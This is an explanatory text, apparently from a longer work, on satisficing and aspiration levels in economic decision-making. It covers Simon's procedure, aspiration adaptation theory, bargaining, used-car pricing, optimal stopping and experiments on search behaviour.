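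Eleven pairs chose the best plan, as maximisers would, but no pair calculated the averages correctly and hardly any tried. Of the eleven, six said they didn't want to risk ending up with 2 points, and six said they wanted the chance of 24. These sound like two aspirations, one for the worst outcome and one for the best, and investing and then stopping is the only plan that would meet both. But Berninghaus and colleagues did not ask the pairs to state aspiration levels, and "avoid the 2, keep the 24" could also be a rule of thumb the pairs made up on the spot. The recordings are better evidence against intentional maximisation than for intentional satisficing.

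### Several goals

The satisficer can treat several goals the same way as several scenarios. Suppose someone wants a flat that costs at most €900 a month, has at least 50 square metres and is no more than 30 minutes from her office.

| Flat | Rent | Size | Journey | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station Road | €880 | 52 m² | 28 minutes | Acceptable |
| Mill Lane | €910 | 75 m² | 10 minutes | Too expensive |
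| Church Street | €700 | 45 m² | 15 minutes | Too small |

In Simon's version of the rule, an option has a list of pay-offs *V*<sub>1</sub>, …, *V<sub>m</sub>*, one for each goal, and is satisfactory if *V<sub>j</sub>* ≥ *k<sub>j</sub>* for every goal *j*, where *k<sub>j</sub>* is the aspiration level for that goal. For rent and travelling time, where less is better, the level is a ceiling. To choose between Station Road and Church Street, a maximiser has to decide how much rent an extra square metre or a shorter journey is worth. The satisficer only has to know whether each flat is cheap enough, big enough and close enough. She can measure the flats in square feet, as long as she converts her aspiration level too. She can also include something she can't measure, such as the neighbourhood, by grading it as poor, fair or good and requiring at least fair.

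Güth and Kliemt give the example of a car manufacturer who wants to stay in business, avoid losses, keep the share price from falling and avoid drastic cuts to the workforce. Few managers could say how many jobs a one per cent rise in the share price is worth, but many could say what they would regard as a drastic cut. If the results depend on next year's demand for cars, the manufacturer may need a separate aspiration level for each goal in each demand scenario. Four goals and three scenarios make twelve levels, so satisficing saves effort only if the manufacturer ignores most combinations of goal and scenario.

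Simon noticed that his rule also covers group decisions, with one pay-off for each member. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) observe in *Simon's bounded rationality* that in all these cases the rule guarantees neither that a satisfactory option exists nor that there is only one. If none of the flats had passed, the woman would have had to decide whether to pay more or travel further, and for that she would have needed at least a rough idea of which mattered more to her.

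### When neither option is good enough

A satisficer faces the earlier choice between a certain 95 and a coin toss that pays 100 for heads and 0 for tails. If she wants 100 in both scenarios, she rejects both options. If she wants 100 for heads but would settle for 0 for tails, she takes the gamble. If she wants 95 for heads and would settle for 0 for tails, she accepts whichever option she considers first.

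People do refuse both options, though this may look like a failure to decide. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which the pay-off depended heavily on a very uncertain event. They disliked an option that promised either a large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the probability. They were also "extremely reluctant" to stick to the options he had given them, and tried to invent others that depended less on the event. The exercise was informal, and a maximiser would also look for other options if she thought she could find something better. But it suggests that experiments which force people to pick one of two lotteries leave out part of what a satisficer would normally do. If a satisficer must choose between two unacceptable options, we cannot predict her choice from her aspirations alone.

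### Just below the level

The woman looking for a flat rejected Mill Lane because it was €10 over her limit, although it was much larger than Station Road and far closer to her office. Most people would think this foolish. The investor who wants 91 in a slump has a similar problem. She rejects a risky investment of 41, which would leave her with 90.65, just as she rejects one of 100, which would leave her with 70, even though the first misses her target by only 0.35 and the second by 21.

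If the investor owes 91 and will lose her home if she can't repay it, she has good reason to treat 90.65 as much worse than 91. Güth thinks aspirations generally work in a similar way. In some of his experiments, participants receive only the amount they aspired to if their choice achieves it in the scenario that occurs, and nothing from the decision if it doesn't. He argues that these payments reflect what we usually mean by an aspiration, because people mainly want to achieve what they aspired to, are quite frustrated if they fail, and care less about gains between one level and the next. This describes someone with a firm target. But the payments also change the decision, since participants who narrowly miss their target lose the whole payment. Those who respond to this may not have felt that way about near misses beforehand.

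Success can also have more than two grades. Simon allowed for a scale with three values, like a win, a draw and a loss in chess. In another experiment Güth describes, a participant who missed her level for one scenario was still paid the highest level she had set for a worse scenario, provided that her result reached it. If the investor aspires to 91 in a slump and 112 in a boom, but gets 110 in a boom, she would receive 91. The payment still drops at each level, but by less.

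For the flat, the most natural reply is that the woman was never sure about €900. She may have picked a round number, and when she sees Mill Lane she realises that €910 is fine. In Jedidi and Kohli's model of how consumers screen products, people can be uncertain whether a given level of an attribute is acceptable. The model also drops the requirement that an option be satisfactory on every criterion. If two out of three are enough, Mill Lane passes, but so does a large flat next to the office at €5,000 a month. She might therefore apply the counting rule only to size and distance, and keep a firm limit on the rent. If she instead raises the limit by a few euros for every extra square metre, she has set an exchange rate between rent and size, and is weighing them as a maximiser would.

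## How aspiration levels are set and revised

We can describe any choice as satisficing if we make up the aspiration levels afterwards. An investor who puts 80 of her 100 into the risky asset ends up with 77 in a slump and 133 in a boom, so we could say these were her aspiration levels. If she had invested 10, we would have said 101.5 and 108.5. Güth warns against using satisficing as a flexible "language" to explain behaviour after the event. To predict a satisficer's choice, we need to know what levels she starts with and how she changes them.

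The best-known account of how firms set aspiration levels is Richard Cyert and James March's behavioural theory of the firm (1963). According to Artinger and colleagues, a firm's aspiration level in this theory depends on its previous level, its own recent results and those of other firms. The simplest version is a weighted average of the three. Suppose a firm aimed for a profit of €6 million last year and made €4 million, while its rivals averaged €5 million. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its new target is 3 + 1.2 + 1 = €5.2 million. A researcher who estimates the weights from earlier years can compare the predicted target with the one the firm sets.

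### Simon's procedure

Simon's own account has three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets it, and take that option.
3. If no option meets it within a fixed period, change the level by a certain amount and go back to step 2.

Simon expected a house seller to start with a high aspiration level, watch the offers come in, and adjust the level "without ever making probability calculations". For example, the seller might start at $18,000, get one offer a week, and lower her level by $1,000 after every two weeks without an acceptable offer.

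| Weeks | Aspiration level | Offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | $18,000 | $15,200, then $16,100 | Rejects both |
| 3–4 | $17,000 | $15,800, then $16,500 | Rejects both |
| 5–6 | $16,000 | $15,400, then $16,300 | Accepts $16,300 |

She takes $16,300 two weeks after refusing $16,500. This would be inconsistent if she had a single fixed level, but it is quite normal under Simon's procedure. (A maximiser may also lower her price as a deadline approaches, but she works out by how much from the odds of further offers.)

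The procedure doesn't specify the seller's starting aspiration level, how long she waits before lowering it or how much she lowers it by, and her result depends on all three. If she had started at $16,000, she would have sold for $16,100 in the second week. If she had started at $18,000 but cut her level by $2,000 at a time, she would have got $16,500 in the fourth week. A researcher who wants to predict the sale therefore has to measure three numbers, which is still far less information than the maximiser's full distribution of future offers.

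Aspiration levels can also rise when satisfactory options are easy to find, though some levels hardly change. Artinger and colleagues describe their earlier research on taxi drivers, in which they compared two utility models with four satisficing rules. For the vast majority of drivers, a rule with a fixed level of either hours or income best predicted when a shift would end.

Someone who can't reach her aspiration level could change her plan or her beliefs instead of lowering the level. In *Satisficing in sales competition*, Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues had participants play competing sellers. Each participant chose how much to sell, guessed what the other seller would do, and stated the profit she aspired to. If the three didn't fit together, she had to revise at least one, and participants tended to revise the aspiration.

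### Several goals: aspiration adaptation theory

With several goals, the satisficer also has to decide which level to change. Sauermann and Selten's theory from 1962, called aspiration adaptation theory, deals with goals that have no common measure. In a lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Selten explained it with two goals, such as profit and market share. The theory has four main parts:

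- Each goal has a ladder of possible aspiration levels.
- An order of urgency determines which goal the decision maker tries to raise first. The order can change as she moves up the ladders.
- If her levels are out of reach, she lowers one particular goal, the "retreat variable", until they are attainable.
- She stops when her levels are attainable and she can't raise any of them by a step without lowering another. She then carries out the plan that achieves them.

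For example, a manager's ladder for profit might have steps of €2 million, and her ladder for market share steps of five percentage points. The table shows the highest profit the firm could make at each market share. The manager doesn't know these figures, but she can ask her departments whether a particular combination of profit and market share is possible.

| Market share | Highest possible profit this year | Highest possible profit next year |
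|---|---|---|
| 10% | €9.0m | €5.0m |
| 15% | €8.5m | €4.5m |
| 20% | €7.0m | €3.5m |
| 25% | €4.5m | €2.5m |
| 30% | €1.0m | €0 |

She starts from last year's levels, a profit of €4 million and a market share of 15%. Profit is more urgent to her until it reaches €6 million, and after that market share is more urgent.

| Profit | Market share | Possible? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4m | 15% | Yes | Raise profit |
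| €6m | 15% | Yes | Raise market share |
| €6m | 20% | Yes | Try a higher market share |
| €6m | 25% | No | Try a higher profit instead |
| €8m | 20% | No | Return to €6m and 20% and carry out that plan |

The manager would have ended with a profit of €8 million and a market share of 15% if profit had always been more urgent, and with €4 million and 25% if market share had been. At each point she only has to judge which goal needs raising next, whereas a maximiser would compare these two results with the one she reached.

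Next year business is worse, and €6 million with 20% is no longer possible. Suppose profit is her retreat variable. She tries €4 million with 20%, which is also impossible, and then €2 million with 20%, which is possible. She can't raise profit from there, but she can raise market share to 25%, where she stops. She has given up €4 million of profit and gained five points of market share that she hadn't asked for. She never tried €4 million with 15%, which was possible and which many managers would prefer. If the steps on her profit ladder had been €1 million, she would have stopped at €3 million and 20%. The theory doesn't use exchange rates, but the result depends on which profit levels are on her ladder, and the theory doesn't explain how she chose them.

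Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch tested parts of the theory by having participants run a simulated monopoly for fifty periods. Participants knew which variables affected which others and in what direction, but not by how much. They could choose their own goals, such as profit, quality or brand awareness, and set a level for each. They then learned from a computer whether the levels were attainable and whether they could raise any of them. In 92% of periods they ended up with more than one goal. The theory predicts that people will raise exactly one level if they can, lower exactly one if their levels are unattainable, and otherwise carry out the plan.

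Selten scored the theory by subtracting the proportion of possible changes it allowed from the proportion of actual changes it predicted correctly, because a theory that allows almost any change will usually be right. He called the score quite high compared with other experiments. This supports the idea that people adjust one goal at a time, but these three predictions don't cover the order of urgency or the choice of retreat variable. The software also asked participants for their goals and aspiration levels and gave correct answers about what was possible, so they had more help than a real manager would.

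Participants whose goals covered short-term profit, quality and brand awareness tended to make higher profits, because neglecting quality or advertising raises profit now and lowers it later. The most successful participant, who always had goals for all three, made more than 94% of the highest possible profit.

In another experiment, participants ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. One group could set a safety goal, the highest default rates that the institution should be able to survive, without estimating how likely a crisis was. A control group chose investments and borrowing without setting goals. As quiet periods passed, the control group took more and more risk, while those who set goals increased their risk much less. Selten's explanation is that people learn nothing about crises from quiet periods, and that having to state a goal makes them notice this.

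### Bargaining

The German economist Reinhard Tietz studied how people lower their aspiration levels when they bargain. According to Güth, Tietz and his co-workers had participants fill in a questionnaire before negotiating. It asked for their initial demand, the points at which they would threaten to break off and would actually do so, and other such levels. Participants could then negotiate quite freely. The two sides typically came down the same number of levels, and most ended up with their second or third highest.

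Suppose a union and an employer negotiate a pay rise:

| | Union | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest aspiration | 9% | 1% |
| Second | 8% | 5% |
| Third | 6% | 6% |
| Lowest | 4% | 7% |

After two steps each, they agree on 6%. The employer has moved five percentage points and the union three. Equal concessions in percentage points would have led them to 5%. *Refining Raiffa* (2019) builds this difference into American decision theorist Howard Raiffa's model of price negotiations. Raiffa's solution is a single price that is fair in terms of money, while the revised model has a range of solutions that are fair in terms of aspiration levels.

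Counting steps makes sense only if the two ladders are comparable. If the union had an extra level at 7%, it would still be asking for 7% after two steps, and the two sides would not yet agree. In Tietz's studies, the questionnaire gave both sides similar ladders, which may have helped produce the equal number of steps. Güth considers the ladder structure arbitrary, and participants in his own investment experiments instead state a level for each scenario. Still, Tietz's participants stated their levels before they negotiated, so he could compare their concessions with aspirations he had not inferred from the bargaining.

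### Used-car dealers

In the largest field study of Simon's procedure, *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) tracked the prices of used BMWs. They followed advertisements for two models, the 320 and the more expensive 730, on the German website Autoscout for 15 months from December 2010. They grouped cars that were identical in 27 advertised respects, including mileage to the nearest 10,000 km. This left 16,356 cars, from 628 dealers, whose prices they could trace from the first day of advertising to the last.

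Three numbers describe each dealer, the same three that Simon's procedure left open for the house seller. The starting price is expressed as a position between the cheapest matching car (0) and the most expensive (1), and the average dealer started at 0.46. Dealers who changed their prices waited 33 days on average and then cut them by about 3.4%. If matching cars cost between €24,000 and €28,000, a dealer with these average values would start at €25,840, drop to about €24,960 after a month, and to about €24,110 a month later.

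Artinger and Gigerenzer conclude that 97% of the dealers used an aspiration-level rule:

| Pricing rule | Share of dealers | Share of cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the price at regular intervals | 51% | 64% |
| Cut the price at shorter and shorter intervals | 27% | 31% |
| Never change the price | 19% | 3% |
| Other | 3% | 2% |

The 97% includes dealers who never changed a price and so gave no evidence of adjustment. Without them, the figure is 78%. But the dealers who never changed a price had only about four cars each in the data, and some may have sold their cars before a cut was due. Dealers who cut their prices accounted for 95% of the cars.

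The rule explains an oddity that Artinger and Gigerenzer call the "cheap twin paradox". One of them was looking for a car and found two practically identical ones at the same dealership, the first more than 10% cheaper than the second. If the cheaper car has been there longer, it has had more price cuts. For 14% of the cars, the same dealer was offering a matching car at a different price on the same day.

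Dealers with more competition waited less time before cutting a price. Regions had between 1 and 19 dealers, and each additional dealer shortened the wait by about 3%, though by less in densely populated regions. An extra 100 inhabitants per square kilometre also shortened the wait by about 3%. Artinger and Gigerenzer argue that a dealer with many potential buyers and many rivals to watch can tell sooner that a price is too high. Waits were longer in richer regions, and 20% longer at official BMW partners. The starting price and the size of the cut did not vary with the number of competitors. Local conditions explain only about 3% of the variation in waiting times.

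Artinger and Gigerenzer compared the rule with economist Hal Varian's 1980 equilibrium model, in which some buyers look for the cheapest offer and others don't compare prices. Sellers choose their prices at random within a range, because rivals could undercut any price they could predict. As the number of sellers grows, each has less chance of being the cheapest, and more of them profit by charging a high price to buyers who don't compare. The model therefore predicts that the average price and the spread of prices will both rise with the number of offers. Both did rise, and each additional matching car was associated with an increase of more than €130 in the price of an average BMW 320. Two competing equilibrium models mispredicted the spread, the average price or both.

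Varian's model did not describe what individual dealers did. If dealers had picked prices at random, about half of their price changes would have been increases, but 97% were cuts. The model also doesn't predict that a dealer will start high and keep the same price for weeks. So the model's success in predicting the market is no evidence that sellers intentionally maximise.

Artinger and Gigerenzer estimate that dealers made an average profit of 18% per car and would have made only 7% with Varian's random prices. Some of this gap may come from how the two figures were calculated. The 18% assumes that every car sold at its last advertised price, while the 7% comes from a formula that divides the profit by the number of matching cars, as if there were only one buyer for the whole group.

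Artinger and Gigerenzer also interviewed 55 dealers. 88% said they reconsider a price after a fixed interval, and 72% said they start with a higher price than their competitors. About 30% decide the size of a price cut when they first set the price, while the others look at the market again before cutting. The dealers also rated nine explanations of why prices stay the same for so long. The only two that scored above 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 were preferring prices with attractive endings (3.0) and waiting to see whether a car will sell at the current price (2.9).

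The interviews make it likely that dealers follow the rule deliberately, but they don't show whether dealers are satisficers in the sense used here. Starting with a high price and lowering it slowly is also a sensible way to find the buyer who will pay most. Artinger and Gigerenzer compare it to a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. A dealer who intends to get the highest possible price but doesn't know what buyers will pay might do the same.

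### When adjusting leads to the best choice

Gilboa and Schmeidler argue in *Case Based Optimization* that it is in some sense "optimal" for an aspiration level to adjust. A level that stays too high or too low leads to poor choices, and one that stays too high also causes constant frustration.

Bendor, Kumar and Siegel (2009), in *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic*, study how well a satisficer does in the long run. In their mathematical model, satisficing can lead to optimal behaviour in one class of problems, and leads to sensible but suboptimal behaviour in all others. Some of their predictions are about "bandit problems", in which someone repeatedly chooses between gambling machines without knowing how well each one pays.

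An example of our own shows how both results can occur. A woman plays one of two machines, A or B, in each round. If the payoff reaches her aspiration level, she plays the same machine again; otherwise she switches. After each round, she moves her aspiration level halfway towards the payoff she just received.

Suppose first that A always pays 10 and B always pays 6. Simon's advice to start high works here, because if her aspiration level starts anywhere above 6, she will end up playing A for good. Her level can never fall as low as 6, so B always disappoints her, and her level is eventually low enough for A to satisfy her. But if she starts with a level of 5 and tries B first, she is satisfied. Her level then rises towards 6 without ever passing it, and she never tries A.

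Now suppose that A pays 10 in 80% of rounds and B in 40%, and that both otherwise pay nothing. If her level starts between 0 and 10, it stays there, so a payoff of 10 always satisfies her and a payoff of 0 never does. She leaves A after 20% of the rounds she plays on it, and B after 60%. In the long run she must switch from A to B as often as from B to A. If *x* is the proportion of rounds she spends on A, then

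0.2*x* = 0.6(1 − *x*), which means *x* = 0.75.

She earns 7 per round on average, more than the 6 she would get by choosing at random but less than the 8 she would get by always playing A. Adjusting her level makes no difference, because any level between 0 and 10 makes a payoff of 10 satisfactory and a payoff of 0 unsatisfactory. If A paid 10 every time, she would never leave it once she had found it, and her behaviour would be optimal in the long run. With this rule, an ambitious satisficer finds the best machine and stays with it if it always meets her aspiration level, but keeps leaving it if it sometimes falls short.

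She can do better by being more patient. If she switches only after two disappointments in a row, she stays on A for 30 rounds at a time on average and on B for about 4.4. She then spends 87% of her time on A and earns about 7.5 per round, but she also takes longer to leave B. The used-car dealers show similar patience when they keep a price for a month before deciding it is too high.

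## Searching for options and deciding when to stop

There is an argument that satisficing is just maximising once we count the cost of search. A seller who takes the first good offer saves the time and money she would have spent waiting for a better one. The economist George Stigler brought such costs into the standard theory in 1961. On this view, an aspiration level is the price at which further search is no longer worth its cost.

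### The best acceptance level

Suppose someone is selling a piano. Offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. She can have as many as she likes, but each costs her *k* in advertising.

If her best offer so far is *a*, the next one will beat it with probability (100 − *a*)/100. When it does, it will be higher by (100 − *a*)/2 on average. The chance of another offer is therefore worth

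(100 − *a*)² / 200

to her. She should continue as long as this is more than *k*, so her best acceptance level is

*a* = 100 − √(200*k*).

If each offer costs 2, the level is 80. With 80 in hand, she has a one in five chance that the next offer will beat it, by an average of 10. Her expected gain from another offer is therefore 2, which equals its cost. The level falls to 60 if each offer costs 8.

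| Acceptance level | Average number of offers | Average selling price | Left after costs of 2 per offer | Left after costs of 8 per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 75 | 71.0 | 59.0 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 | 58.3 |
| 80 | 5.0 | 90 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 95 | 75.0 | 15.0 |

When each offer costs 2 to obtain, a satisficer who wants 80 for her piano, perhaps because that is what she paid for it, behaves like the maximiser: both refuse 79 and accept 81. A satisficer who wants only 70 is 1.7 worse off on average, so a rough idea of a good price can serve her almost as well as the maximiser's calculation. Setting the target too high is more dangerous, especially if search is expensive.

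### What each seller needs to know

The philosopher David Schmidtz discusses such cases in *Rationality within Reason* (1992), noting that a satisficer and a maximiser may stop at the same place but do so "for different reasons and require different information". The satisficer stops because the offer meets her aspiration level, so she needs to know only the offer and that level. The maximiser stops because the likely gain from another offer no longer covers its cost, which she can judge only if she knows that cost and the distribution of offers.

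If the price of an advertisement rises from 2 to 8, the maximiser lowers her level to 60 at once. She would now accept an offer of 70, which she would have refused before. The satisficer still refuses it. Under Simon's procedure for adjusting aspirations, the satisficer lowers her level only after failing to find an acceptable offer for some time. If she allows herself three more offers, there is a 49% chance that one will reach 80 and she will sell without changing her level.

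News about buyers has the same effect. If both sellers learn that offers now range only from 0 to 50, the maximiser who pays 2 per offer lowers her level to about 36. The satisficer may keep paying for advertisements, hoping for an offer of 80 that can't come, until repeated failures lower her level.

A falling level is not enough to identify a satisficer, though. A maximiser who doesn't know what pianos sell for will also lower hers after a few poor offers, because they suggest that buyers pay less than she thought. A sudden change in the cost of search is a better test, because it gives her no information about buyers and a maximiser should still respond to it immediately.

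The satisficer can also respond to failure by searching more widely. Simon thought persistent people would mainly look for more options, and others would mainly lower their aspirations. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, simulated managers who could do both. When the managers' decisions depended heavily on one another, they searched intensely and their aspiration levels swung up and down, sometimes below zero. Adjusting after failure works less smoothly when a colleague's decision may have caused the failure.

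Could the satisficer be estimating the costs and benefits of search without saying so? Schmidtz thinks that this attributes to people calculations they often don't perform and intentions they often don't have. Someone choosing toothpaste could look for the exact point at which trying another brand stops being worthwhile. But she would have to find that point too, and she might need to know how likely she is to come across a better brand. For toothpaste, this information may not be worth collecting. Wall reports a similar objection from Gigerenzer, who argues that Stigler's rule can demand more time, knowledge and calculation than choosing among options that are all known in advance. (Deciding how long to spend on the estimate would be a further problem of the same kind.)

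Schmidtz suggests that satisficing makes most sense for people who know exactly what they want. Before looking for a house, his acquaintance Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted and decided to take the first house that had at least 85% of them. The first house he saw scored 85%, and he bought it. Someone with a vaguer idea might do better to look for a month and take the best house she has seen. Her time limit limits her effort, whereas Rosenberg's 85% threshold limited how good a house he held out for.

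### Deadlines and the secretary problem

A maximiser's acceptance level also falls as she runs out of offers. Suppose advertising is free but only a fixed number of buyers will come, and the seller must answer each before the next arrives. If one more buyer is still to come, she should accept anything above 50, the average offer. If two are still to come, refusing the present offer is worth 62.5, because she can take the next one if it exceeds 50 and otherwise wait for the last. In general, the level with *m* buyers still to come is

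*v<sub>m</sub>* = 50 + *v*<sub>*m*−1</sub>² / 200, where *v*<sub>1</sub> = 50.

This gives 74 with four buyers to come, 85 with nine and 89 with fourteen. Like Simon's house seller, the maximiser lowers her price as the weeks go by, but she can write down the entire schedule before she meets any buyers, and the particular offers she turns down don't affect it.

In the "secretary problem", an employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order. She can rank those she has seen but doesn't know how good the others will be. She must accept or reject each applicant on the spot, and she succeeds only if she hires the best one. Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning When to Stop Searching* that the best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% (1/*e*) of applicants and then take the first one who is better than all of them. With ten applicants, she rejects the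 first three and has a 40% chance of hiring the best. With very many applicants, the chance is about 37%.

The best of the rejected applicants serves as her aspiration level. She is still a maximiser, because she chose this rule to get the highest chance of success. A satisficer might also interview a few people first to learn what to expect, but she would do so to set a reasonable standard and would not need the 37% figure.

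If the employer knows how ability is distributed, she can raise her chance of hiring the best of seven applicants from 41% to 62%. To do so, she should accept the first applicant only if that person is in roughly the top 12% by ability, and relax this requirement as fewer applicants remain.

### Choosing from a list of sums

In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin studied how people decide when to stop searching. Students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts. Each amount was written in words as a sum, like "seven minus two plus four minus one", so participants had to work out its value. Simple sums had three operations and complex ones had seven. Most amounts were small, with an average of $4 and a maximum of $35, and participants saw a graph of the distribution beforehand.

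In a standard version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit. They missed the best amount 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per round. With 40 complex sums, they missed it 65% of the time and gave up $7.12.

These final choices don't show whether participants stopped early or made arithmetic mistakes. To distinguish the two, the main experiment let 76 students change their selection as often as they liked during two minutes. The computer then picked a random moment and paid them the amount they had selected then. Since they didn't know which moment would count, it was in their interest to always select the best amount they had found so far. Caplin and colleagues recorded provisional choices in 1,066 rounds this way.

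When participants switched, they usually switched to a higher amount, as we would expect if they worked out the sums one by one and kept the best. For 68 of the 76, this pattern was clearly stronger than random switching would produce. Caplin and colleagues then estimated at what amount these 68 participants stopped searching:

| | List of 10 | List of 20 | List of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping level, simple sums | $9.54 | $11.18 | $15.54 |
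| Stopping level, complex sums | $6.36 | $9.95 | $10.84 |

The levels fit about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78% with complex ones, compared with the 50% expected if participants stopped at random. Participants stopped quickly when the first amount they found was high, so they were not simply searching for a fixed time. Errors in arithmetic alone cannot explain the results either. Participants missed the best of 40 complex sums 81% of the time, compared with about 44% in a simulation where they read every list to the end and only misjudged some amounts.

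A maximiser who weighs the effort of searching would also have a stopping level, so the fit by itself doesn't favour either model. The effect of complexity doesn't either, because complex sums take more effort and a maximiser should therefore settle for less, as participants did.

The effect of the number of options is harder to reconcile with maximising. As in the piano seller's formula, the best stopping level doesn't depend on the number of options, yet participants set much higher levels for longer lists. With this distribution of amounts, someone who has found *a* dollars gains about 4*e*<sup>−*a*/4</sup> dollars on average from working out one more sum. In the standard version, participants with a clear stopping level stopped at $10.05 with 10 simple sums and at $16.38 with 40. If they were maximising their earnings, they must have valued the effort of one more sum at about 32 cents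 in the short list but less than 7 cents in the long one, although the sums were equally difficult.

A satisficer might set her level by what she thinks the list contains. The best of 10 such amounts averages about $12 and the best of 40 about $17, so she can reasonably hope for more from a longer list. Caplin and colleagues suggest that participants may have applied a rule of thumb from everyday life, where people often search more in larger sets to find out what is available.

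The random payment moment allowed a second test. As the two minutes passed, further search became less likely to affect a participant's earnings, so a maximiser should have gradually lowered her stopping level. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that participants did so. Stopping levels were lower than in the standard version in four of the six conditions, as the maximising model predicts, but this is weak support.

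The experiment's results fit satisficing better than optimal search, but they don't show what participants were aiming for. Caplin and colleagues inferred from the choices what amount would be good enough, rather than asking participants, and assumed that this level was the same for everyone in the same condition, apart from random variation.

### Three seconds to choose a snack

Researchers can test satisficing more directly when they have a record of everything a person looks at. In *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) derives two predictions. A satisficer should choose the last option she looked at, unless she has looked at all of them. She should also be more likely to stop searching if the best option she has seen so far is a good one.

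Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, used an eye tracker to obtain such a record. Forty-one students at the California Institute of Technology, who had not eaten for three hours, rated 70 snacks from −5 to 5. They then made 75 choices from screens showing 4, 9 or 16 snacks, with three seconds for each choice. Afterwards they could eat the snack they had picked in one randomly chosen round.

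Reutskaja and colleagues compared three rules for when to stop looking at snacks and choose one. A maximiser for whom looking has no downside would look at as many snacks as possible and then choose the best. A satisficer would take the first snack above a certain rating, or the best she had seen if time ran out. A hybrid chooser would become steadily more likely to stop as time passed and as the best snack seen so far got better.

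The hybrid rule fitted best. Participants became gradually more likely to stop as they saw more snacks, whereas a maximiser would have kept searching until she had seen them all or run out of time. Participants also did not stop abruptly once they found a snack that was good enough. Even when they were looking at a snack they liked very much, with at least a second left, they stopped searching no more than half the time.

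Averaging over people with different aspiration levels produces a gradual rise even if each person stops abruptly at her own level. This could explain part of the result, but it doesn't easily explain why participants so often kept looking after finding one of their favourites. Glancing at another snack took only about a third of a second, so they had little to lose by continuing. The experiment therefore counts against a strict satisficing rule for very quick choices, but we can conclude less from it about the piano seller, who has to pay for every offer.

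Participants chose the best snack they had seen 76% of the time when there were 4 snacks and 69% when there were 16. They chose it 83% of the time if they had seen it last, but only 38% if they had looked at four others since, perhaps because they had forgotten where it was. Looking at everything and then going back to the best relies on memory, while a satisficer who takes what she is looking at doesn't have to remember anything.

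Lu and Hutchinson (2017) tracked the eyes of online shoppers and also found that a fixed threshold did not fit best. A model in which shoppers consider the whole of their remaining search fitted better than both a fixed threshold and a model in which they look only one step ahead. It predicted that how long shoppers searched would depend on whether the page listed products from best to worst or from worst to best by their own preferences, and a second experiment confirmed this. A fixed threshold would also make the order matter, since shoppers find an acceptable product sooner if the best ones come first, so the better fit is more informative than the effect of the order.

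### Learning when to stop

People can learn good stopping levels through practice. Goldstein and colleagues put a version of the secretary problem online as a game in which players opened up to 7 or 15 boxes of money one by one. They won only if they stopped at the box with the most money. Players didn't know how the amounts were distributed, but the distribution stayed the same across games, so they could learn it. In all, 6,537 unpaid players completed 48,336 games.

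In their first game, players won less often than someone using the 37% rule would have. They caught up by about the second game, and after a few more games their win rate was within 5 to 10 percentage points of the highest possible, which is 62% for 7 boxes and 60% for 15. Models in which players stop at a threshold described their decisions best, and the estimated thresholds were soon close to the optimal ones.

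They learned this even though a game's outcome could mislead them. A player who carelessly rejected a very good box sometimes won because a better one happened to follow, and in the next game she tended to search for too long again. This effect had disappeared by the fifth game. Several earlier studies had found no learning, even when participants earned money for success. In most of them, participants had information about the distribution before they started, so they had less to learn.

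These players behaved much like maximisers, but they could win only by choosing the best box. Goldstein and colleagues didn't model how players changed their thresholds between games. The players may have estimated the chances better each time, or just raised their thresholds after stopping too early and lowered them after stopping too late.

*When to Stop* (Angelovski and Güth, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants saw up to 5, 10 or 15 values between 24 and 123, one at a time, and earned the value they accepted, even if it was not the highest. In some versions, they first stated the lowest value they would accept at each point. With 15 values to come, a participant maximises expected earnings by setting an initial minimum of about 113. Around 70% of participants set a lower minimum. With only 5 values, about half or fewer did.

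Participants didn't lose much by setting their levels too low. With 15 values, they earned between 102 and 112 on average, depending on the version and the round, while the optimal plan would have earned about 113. As the piano seller's table showed, a level somewhat below the best one does nearly as well.

More surprisingly, many participants raised their level at some point even though they had fewer values left. When they had to state all their levels in advance, 27% of those who had started with short searches and 43% of those who had started with long ones raised a level. When they stated each level only as they reached it, 6% did. A maximiser would not do this, because she has less to hope for with every value she rejects. Simon's satisficer would not either, because he lowers his level after a series of disappointments. Angelovski and Güth think that some participants imagined a long,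 unsuccessful search and wanted it to end in success after all.

### Taxi drivers and their targets

A taxi driver who can choose her own hours has to decide every day when to stop. Suppose she goes home as soon as she has earned $200. If she earns $20 an hour on Monday and $40 an hour on Tuesday, she works ten hours on Monday and five on Tuesday, and makes $400. By working seven and a half hours on both days, she could have made $450 in the same total time. A maximiser should generally work longer on the day with the higher hourly earnings.

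In 1997, Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler found that New York taxi drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour, and concluded that the drivers had daily income targets. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, repeated and extended their analysis with every taxi trip in the city from 2009 to 2013. He found that drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, whether or not they had expected the higher earnings, as maximisers would. This also weakens the popular explanation that taxis are scarce in the rain because drivers reach their targets early and go home.

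In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, Thakral and Tô (2021) offer a way to reconcile the two results. They found that drivers were more likely to stop after earning more, but that money earned late in the shift had a much stronger effect than money earned earlier. In their model, a driver works towards a target that slowly adjusts to what she earns. If she makes an unexpected $30 in the morning, her target has risen by the afternoon and she keeps working. If she makes it just before she would normally think about stopping, her target hasn't adjusted yet and she goes home. A study that uses only the day's total earnings will miss this difference.

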